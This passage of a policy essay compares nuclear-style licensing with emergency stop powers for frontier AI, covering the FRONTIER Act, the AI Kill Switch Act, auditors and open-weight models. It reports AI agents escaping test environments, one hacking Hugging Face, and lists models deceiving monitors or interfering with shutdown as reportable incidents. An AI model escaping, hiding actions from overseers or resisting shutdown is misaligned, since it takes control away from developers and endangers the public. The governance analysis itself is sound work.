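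An agency might also lack the expertise to decide which models deserve a license. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that "do not yet exist". Without good methods, an agency might either approve every model or delay them all.

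Officials would also need expertise to use a stop power. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that authorizing a shutdown is easier than knowing what evidence should trigger one, who has the authority to act, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Still, a stop power requires less of officials than a license does, because they need to judge only the models that look dangerous, not every new one.

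### Free speech

A license to publish software may conflict with the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a license to export encryption source code, because the requirement restrained speech in advance. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. According to JD Supra's *March 2026*, a Trump administration executive order told the Commerce Department to look for state AI laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures.

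The best reply to the free-speech objection is that nobody reads a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. They are dangerous because of what they do when someone runs them, so a court might treat a license as a rule about a product rather than speech. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers would have an even weaker claim, since it does not publish the software. Courts have not settled the question for AI models.

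Stop orders could raise the same problem, because an order not to release a model also restrains its publisher. But a stop order that made the government prove danger would be easier to defend than a license that made the company prove its model safe, if judges applied the rule from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) to AI models. In that film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor had to carry the burden of proof and that a court had to decide quickly.

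### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Capitol Releases, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he also saw flaws.

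Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model only after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

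The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or near, even if the disaster is not. If tests showed that a model had a 5 percent chance of helping someone cause a deadly epidemic within three years, the secretary could argue that this risk already exists and is material. A developer would say that Congress meant "imminent" in its ordinary sense, and a court might agree.

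The procedure has two stages. The secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the secretary can issue the order without warning. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and the reasons. It lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

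Northgate, the imaginary developer from the previous section, would have 10 days to ask for a hearing after receiving a provisional order. The Commerce Department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show Northgate the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the secretary, who had stopped Northgate's model, would also make the decision.

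Northgate could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order, unless it claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. It could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales from the model before a judge looked at the evidence. A federal court in Washington, D.C., could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force while the court reviewed it, unless the court decided otherwise.

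Defying an order would carry heavy penalties. The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation for each day, and a person who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Ten million dollars is ten times the minimum fine in S. 2938, and about 12 percent of a day's revenue for a developer that takes in $30 billion a year. The threat of prison probably matters more, because executives can't pass it on to shareholders.

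To prevent evasion, the bill would also extend an order to modified versions of the model and, unless the order exempted them, to later models trained largely on the stopped model's outputs. Northgate could not simply copy the model's abilities into a new one and release that instead.

The bill would also limit the government by making an emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not use an export letter for that purpose, as it arguably did when it cut off Anthropic's models in June. It might cite a different reason, such as espionage, but a developer could sue and argue that the reason was a pretext.

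One criticism is that the bill would show officials many problems they could not act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident a developer must report need not involve harm. For example, a developer would have to report a model that deceived it to get around monitoring, but the secretary could not stop the model unless it posed a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

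Trahan's revisions of November 2026 include corrective orders. These could give officials an option between a fine and a shutdown, much as the NRC can order changes to a plant without closing it.

### The kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day, shortly after an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be technically able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). This addresses a practical problem with every stop order, since a company can't obey one without a reliable way to switch the model off.

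Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The action would have to be proportionate, so DHS might only block certain accounts. Covered incidents include:

- a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model hiding an ability or action from a monitoring system
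- unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a loss of control, such as a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend

DHS could therefore act on much smaller events than the commerce secretary could under the FRONTIER Act. If a model hid its actions from a monitor, DHS could order a shutdown even if nobody had been hurt. But if laboratory tests showed that a model could explain how to make a nerve agent, DHS would have no grounds for an order until a covered incident occurred, while the commerce secretary might be able to act at once.

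An order would take effect without a hearing. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $20 million a day, twice the civil penalty in the FRONTIER Act, but there would be no prison term.

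The bill might not have covered the incident that helped prompt it. It excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or other structured testing, and it applies only to technology that a company offers to others. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent that attacked Hugging Face combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased model, and OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agent left its controlled environment, while OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied, at least to the unreleased model. It would be better for the bill's text to settle this question than for DHS and OpenAI to dispute it during an attack.

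Open-weight models are another gap. In an article posted by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect them, because a company can't fix a model that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act does somewhat better, since the secretary could stop a developer from publishing the weights, but officials would need to recognize the danger before publication.

### The Senate draft and the other proposals

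Three senators were negotiating a bill in September that would give the government power to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the best public account of the bill, a Reuters report.

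The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get or who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. If a developer had to submit each model and wait for the results, a power to block its release would be close to a license. The main remaining difference would be whether the developer could release the model if the experts found nothing definite. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week, but no text was public as of September 14.

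Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed an AI Safety Board that would get access to models 45 days before their release. Cruz blocked the bill. Early access would make stop orders more useful, because officials can hardly stop a dangerous release if they first see the model when the public does. The June executive order calls for access up to 30 days before wider release, but companies can refuse.

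The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. It would also create "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still taking advice on the legal text.

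| Proposal | Who could act | What they would have to find | Penalty for defying an order | How a company could contest it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | The government; details unsettled | The model is unsafe | Not public | Federal court | No public text in mid-September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | A covered incident has occurred | Up to $20 million a day | Petition to DHS, then a federal appeals court | Introduced July 23 |
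| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million per violation per day; prison if willful | Commerce Department hearing, then federal court after a final order | Introduced July 23; Trahan revisions in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Not named in the sponsors' announcement | Serious and immediate danger | Civil penalties; amounts not announced | "Due process"; details not announced | Outline released November 19 |

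None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had worked on the bill, was pushing in August for a September committee vote and new language on containing models. House leaders instead put off AI legislation until after the election. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will expire.

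The new Congress may be more willing to act. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) says many called the November results a "blue tidal wave" and expects more congressional scrutiny of AI companies. But to pass a law, Democrats would still need a president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

Whether to override state AI laws is a major obstacle to agreement. When Obernolte and Trahan published an early draft in June, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding those laws a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors later narrowed the preemption provision, but the July text would still stop states from requiring approval before a model's release to reduce catastrophic risks. It would create a federal power to stop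 a model while ruling out a state license. The SAFE AI Act would leave states free to adopt stricter rules.

### Who has to prove what

Under a license, a company must show that it is fit to operate, whereas most stop orders require the government to show that the company's model is dangerous. The difference matters most when neither side has much evidence, which is common with new AI models. If nobody can tell whether Northgate's model is safe, a strict licensing body would keep it off the market, while officials with only a stop power would have to leave it on.

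A license requirement gives a developer a reason to test its model thoroughly and hand over the results, because poor evidence will delay the release. If officials can only order a model stopped, the developer may prefer to test less thoroughly, since its own results could become the government's evidence for a stop order. Reporting duties and audits can reduce this problem, but the developer would still decide much of what to test.

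The contrast between licensing and a power to stop a model is less sharp in practice. A license is only as strict as the standard for getting one, and the 2023 Blumenthal-Hawley framework required tests without requiring good results. An agency under pressure to approve models quickly might also require strong evidence of danger before it refused one. And if a reactor owner challenges an immediate shutdown, NRC staff face almost the same burden that the FRONTIER Act would put on the commerce secretary.

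### Does the difference matter in an emergency?

Suppose Northgate's model starts breaking into hospital networks. Officials could suspend an NRC-style license that day. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order that day if the attacks threatened enough harm, and DHS could do the same under the kill switch bill. Officials could use any of these powers before a hearing, and Northgate would have to obey while it objected. In the first few days, whether officials knew about the attacks and whether Northgate could switch the model off would matter more than which of the three powers they had.

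The two powers would differ weeks later, when Northgate might have blocked the attacks without finding out why the model started them. A licensing body could keep the model offline until Northgate explained the cause and showed that it had been fixed. To keep it offline, the commerce secretary would have to make a formal finding of imminent catastrophic risk within 45 days and a new one every 90 days after that. If the attacks had stopped and nobody understood them, the finding might be hard to support, and Northgate could turn the model back on when the order ran out.

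The NRC kept Peach Bottom shut for 748 days. Under the time limits in the FRONTIER Act, doing so would have taken a provisional order, a final order and seven renewals. The first order might have been easy to justify, but by 1988 the main doubt was about the company's managers, not sleeping operators. That doubt was a good reason to make the company show it had changed, but the NRC would have found it hard to call it an imminent catastrophe every three months.

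The secretary could shift some of the work to the developer while an order was in force. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary could allow a model to run only with particular safeguards. Northgate could apply to have the order lifted by showing that it had met the conditions, and would get an answer within 14 days. For those weeks it would be in a similar position to a reactor owner seeking a restart. But Northgate could also wait for the order to expire, which Philadelphia Electric could not do.

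The kill switch bill is an exception. It sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. DHS would have to establish that an incident had occurred, but after that the company might have to persuade DHS or a court to let it resume. This would protect the public better from a fault that nobody understands. It would also let DHS keep a model off the market for longer than the danger justified, so Congress would probably want to add limits.

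### Does it matter in ordinary times?

Most of the NRC's work does not involve emergencies, and the same would presumably be true of an AI regulator. Suppose an employee reveals that Northgate's managers faked half of the safety tests on a model that has been on sale for three months and has caused no known harm.

A regulator with the NRC's powers could suspend Northgate's license because the regulator would no longer have reasonable assurance that the model was safe. Under the kill switch bill, DHS could do nothing to the model because no covered incident had occurred. The commerce secretary could not do much more under the FRONTIER Act, since faked tests leave the model's danger unknown but don't prove that it is dangerous. The government could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the reporting rules, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from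 Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Northgate could keep selling the model while it redid the tests.

The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for this with licensed auditors. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI development spending above $10 billion over three years would have to retain an independent verification organization, which could see their unredacted records at any time. If the organization determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

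The auditors would be in much the same position as a reactor owner. Each would need a federal license, and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing models. It would lose the license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. An auditor would therefore have good reason to report problems, but developers would have less reason to fix them because they have no license to lose.

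An AI auditor may find a serious weakness that is not an immediate danger, like those behind INPO's early warnings about Peach Bottom. It might warn Northgate, for example, that the company rushed its tests and designed its sandbox poorly. Northgate's executives would know that this warning alone could not lead to a stop order. They might still listen, because ignoring it could contribute to a disaster or a fine. But the emergency power would give the auditor little help until the problem became much worse.

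For this reason, many safety groups think a stop power is too little. ARI (2026) and other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 to ask for binding, government-written safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They did not ask for a license. A developer could still release a model without permission, but if it broke a standard, officials could act against it without having to prove that a catastrophe was near.

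Such standards would remove much of the difference between a stop order and a license. If a law required honest testing and let officials suspend a model whose developer had faked its tests, the Northgate case would end much as it would under a license. The corrective orders in Trahan's revisions could have a similar effect if a developer that ignored one had to stop using the model. A license would still have an advantage for open-weight models, and for models that met every written standard but worried the experts who examined them.

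## Would the threat of losing a license work on an AI company?

A strict license would give officials more power over a developer than a stop order, but it would make companies more careful only if they took the threat of losing the license seriously. That depends on whether officials could stop a model and would be willing to, whether rival companies would help, and whether anyone would notice trouble in time.

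*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many concern weapons and treaties, but a newer group covers domestic regulation, and some of these works examine the NRC as a possible blueprint. Hatz found this group quite optimistic that AI rules could build on proven frameworks, as long as governments adapted them. Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

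### Can officials stop a model?

If the NRC suspends a reactor's license, the owner can't run a copy of the reactor somewhere else. A model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files and enough computers can run it.

A model that only its developer runs is still fairly easy to stop. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone after the commerce secretary's letter in June. Serving a model to millions of people also takes large data centers, which a company can't hide or quickly move.

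A company's internal use of a model is harder to control than its sales. A suspended reactor earns its owner nothing, but a developer that lost permission to sell a model could still use it to write software or to help build the next model. A development license could forbid this, though inspectors would then have to check what the company was running on its own computers.

Open-weight models further limit what a license can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matched each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The real gaps may be longer, because companies may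 have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

If officials had suspended Fable 5.1 on its release, around September 1, anyone could still have downloaded a model with the same score 64 days later, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. If the suspension had lasted 748 days, as Peach Bottom's did, it would have kept that level of ability from the public for less than a tenth of that time.

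Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The secret tests are probably more reliable, since developers can't train a model on secret questions.

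These figures all measure general ability. A regulator would care most about dangerous abilities, and the gap there could be different. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report that an open-weight model could already do harmful hacking work.

An American license requirement could stop Amazon from publishing the weights of its next model, but it couldn't stop Moonshot, a Chinese company. Congress could forbid American companies to offer a Chinese model to their customers, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. As Hatz notes, the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Some of the works in the review propose controlling advanced chips instead, much as governments control uranium, because only a few suppliers make the chips. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and people can run a published model on chips they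 already own.

Even so, the threat of suspension could make an American company more careful. Anthropic would have lost its sales of Fable 5.1 during the suspension, and the arrival of a good free substitute would have made it harder to win the customers back. Open-weight models therefore weaken a license more as a way to keep dangerous abilities from the public than as a way to discipline the companies that hold one. A developer that gives its weights away has less to fear, since it earns little from the model directly and officials can't take the model back once it is released.

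The most useful evidence would be how long open-weight models take to match closed ones specifically on dangerous tasks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If they took two years, suspending one company's model could give the public time to prepare, but if they took two months, even a supporter of licensing should doubt that the suspension would protect people for long.

### Would a government dare?

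When the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, its owner bought electricity elsewhere for an average of about $225,000 a day, so customers kept their power.

Customers of a suspended AI company could also switch to a competitor. A business that relied on Anthropic's models in June could have moved to OpenAI's or Google's, though it would have had to retest its software. In this respect, officials might find it easier to suspend one AI company than to close a large plant in a region that was short of power.

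The threat of losing a license would be much harder to carry out if several AI companies had the same fault. The NRC ordered five reactors to shut in 1979 because the same engineering error affected them all. If the leading AI companies all used a training method that taught models to hide their actions, a consistent regulator would have to stop all of their models at once. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces might then have no good substitute.

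Officials would also worry that taking away an AI company's license could help China overtake the United States, a concern the NRC never had to weigh when closing a plant in Pennsylvania. The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and President Trump has claimed that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). By Raschka's measure, a three-month halt to all American development could let the best Chinese open-weight model catch up, if its developer kept working at the same pace.

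But a government may be more willing to suspend a leading model than this reasoning suggests. The June letter kept one of the leading American models offline for 18 days, despite the competition with China. This is weak evidence that the threat of losing a license would work, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and the letter didn't explain the danger. If companies think officials suspend models for political reasons, they will try harder to please them than to fix their sandboxes.

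An independent agency could apply the threat more evenly, but the NRC is losing its own independence. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects to the shorter licensing deadlines that executive orders imposed in 2025. The orders also told the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy Departments about radiation limits, although both departments have reasons to want AI adopted faster. The journalist Peter Fairley thinks the NRC has become openly supportive of nuclear power (*Are pro-nuclear politics a threat to public safety?*, *Nature*). A new AI regulator would feel pressure to promote its industry from the start because the government already wants the companies to win a race.

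The threat of suspension might work even if a company thinks suspension is unlikely. For example, a developer with revenue of $82 million a day could lose about $7.4 billion in a 90-day suspension. Suppose an auditor wants it to fix its sandbox, which would delay a new model by six weeks. If the model would bring in an extra $4.1 million a day, the delay would cost about $172 million. By the deterrence rule, the company should accept the delay if it thinks ignoring the auditor would raise the chance of suspension by more than 2.3 percentage points. That threshold would be higher if the delay also let a rival take customers permanently.

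Congress could also make suspension less disruptive for the country. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC keep a plant running after revoking its license if the public needs the power, and an AI law could similarly let hospitals and the armed forces keep using a suspended model under supervision. RAND, a research organization, outlines a milder arrangement in which the government would authorize AI developers for federal use. A company that lost its authorization would lose its federal customers but could keep serving everyone else. Officials would probably be more willing to impose this penalty, but companies would have less reason to fear it.

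A single case could settle much of this doubt. Suppose the government suspended the best-selling model of a company it was on good terms with, published its safety reasons, and lifted the suspension only after the company proved it had fixed the problem, even as a Chinese competitor gained ground. Other developers would then have an example like the one Peach Bottom gave utilities. If officials instead found that such a company had faked safety tests and only fined it, the skeptics would have a much stronger case.

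### Would rivals police one another?

Most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies, so one could send its best engineers to a struggling plant in another state without helping a competitor.

AI companies sell similar products to the same people. Huamani reported that in July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development.

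Competition makes peer review harder, but not necessarily impossible. Many American states opened power generation to competition starting in the late 1990s, and INPO survived. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues, like Bhardwaj, that AI companies share a reputation that one disaster could damage. But it also describes federal regulators as an important check on nuclear companies, so it doesn't show that a shared reputation would be enough without a regulator.

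Developers also lack the shared liability that reactor owners have under the Price-Anderson Act. In an essay on insurance, Reddy describes obstacles to creating it for AI. The insurance would be hard to price because insurers have no history of catastrophic accidents to learn from. If a model's answer helped someone cause an epidemic several steps later, it would also be hard to prove that the model was responsible.

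Trade secrets are another obstacle. Utilities don't mind when a visiting INPO inspector takes good ideas home, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic might return with the training methods that made Anthropic's models better. Outside auditors could reduce this risk, but they would have less experience running a frontier company, and their criticism might embarrass a chief executive less than a rival's would.

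It can also be hard to get rivals to join. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, whose author helped design Meta's Oversight Board, uses the board as an example. The board can overrule Meta on what people may post, but it has not attracted industry-wide participation. Such a body may restrain the company that set it up, but it can't stop a less careful competitor.

The Oxford study of aviation and nuclear power is more positive about voluntary work. Simpson and colleagues draw four lessons from each industry and conclude that voluntary initiatives can serve "an important function" in governing frontier AI. They make five recommendations to industry groups through which AI companies cooperate on safety, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. So they seem to want voluntary work to operate alongside government, which is consistent with INPO's record.

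Antitrust law limits how far the companies can coordinate, because it restricts agreements among competitors. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies, arguing that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They didn't object to each company slowing down on its own.

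Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies have certain safety conversations. Altman replied that they could start without one. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three companies had already been talking for several weeks.

Washington mostly disliked the idea of an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new rules and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Hawley, a sponsor of the compulsory testing bill, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. But some senators had earlier tried to add a narrow exemption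 to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Justice Department, for instance, can tell companies in advance whether it objects to a plan. One expert doubted that officials could excuse a slowdown on safety grounds, and cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that 1978 case, engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected this defense.

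Most of the antitrust risk comes from agreeing to slow down, which INPO's methods don't require. Companies could probably compare test methods, share news of incidents and be graded by auditors without agreeing on when to release a model. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The risk would grow if companies jointly punished a careless rival, for example by refusing to sell it computing power.

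A licensing regulator could remove some of these difficulties. If it required every developer to pass the same sandbox inspection, a careful company could wait for the inspection without falling behind its competitors, and companies wouldn't need a private agreement. Companies would also have more reason to report a dangerous competitor, because the regulator could stop it. Something like this may already have happened in June, since the order against Anthropic reportedly followed a discovery by Amazon's researchers. But a company could also use complaints to delay a competitor's better product.

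A developer would provide strong evidence that peer review can work in AI if it let its competitors' engineers inspect its work and then held back a profitable model because of their criticism, while those competitors kept selling theirs. A few cases like that would suggest that AI companies could create their own version of INPO. If developers shared only harmless information and ignored each other's warnings before big releases, Rees's account of the utilities would be a poor guide to AI.

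### Would anyone know in time?

The NRC stations inspectors at every nuclear plant, and they can compare what they see with written limits, such as the number of days a reactor may run without a backup generator.

Even so, a reactor regulator relies on insiders too. The NRC overlooked the missing safety tests at Brunswick for years, and it shut Peach Bottom only after engineers working there came forward.

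An inspector at an AI company might find some violations more easily. If Northgate's license required it to train models without internet access, an inspector could check the network. The inspector could also use computer logs to check whether the company had run its safety tests, just as door records exposed the false signatures at Lakeside.

Discovering how a model might behave in an untested situation would be much harder. Hatz lists several reasons why AI is difficult to oversee, including the opacity of models, unclear safety goals and the sensitivity of the information inspectors would need. In some of the proposals in the review, private auditors would check a company's management and security under public supervision, while a government body would evaluate the models where safety matters most. Other proposals would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a preset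 limit. A regulator could then act if the evidence was poor, without first having to discover the danger itself.

Inspectors would also have to work quickly. Judging by Raschka's figures, Anthropic released Fable 5 around June 9 and Fable 5.1 around September 1, which is 84 days later. At that rate, a company would release eight or nine models between INPO visits. An inspector would probably have to work at the AI company full time, as the NRC's inspectors do at reactors.

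In 2026 the developers themselves told the public about some of the most worrying failures, including the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI had disclosed another escape from the previous weekend, well within California's usual 15-day limit.

This is encouraging, because neither company had a license that might have forced it to be honest. But the public knows only about failures that a company noticed and chose to reveal. Some of the known cases also had outside victims, such as Hugging Face, who might have complained if the developer had stayed silent. If a model deceived its developer's staff during a test, no outsider could report it.

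A license might make companies less open. OpenAI could admit an escape without risking its right to sell models. If admitting one could cost a company months of revenue, it might define an escape very narrowly or avoid looking for one. The NRC reduces this problem by recording most minor violations without a formal citation, so a utility can usually admit a small fault with little penalty. An AI regulator could do the same and reserve suspension for concealment and serious danger.

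Confidential reporting can also help. A pilot writing for CircleID discusses SAFE, a reporting system for AI incidents, and proposes that public institutions help design it without seeing its confidential reports. Engineers may speak more freely under such a system, much as plant staff do with INPO, but a regulator that never sees the reports may not know which company to suspend. The Frontier Model Forum also looks to aviation and nuclear power for lessons, and considers AI's systems for sharing information and reporting incidents to be at an early stage.

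OpenAI's new outside assessors may soon provide a test of whether a licensing body could learn of trouble in time. If assessors working inside a developer found a dangerous fault that its own staff had missed, before the model reached customers, there would be good reason to think it could. If a former employee instead revealed that a developer had hidden a model's escape for six months while assessors worked in the same building, it would be hard to keep relying on voluntary disclosure. It would also suggest that government inspectors might have missed the escape.
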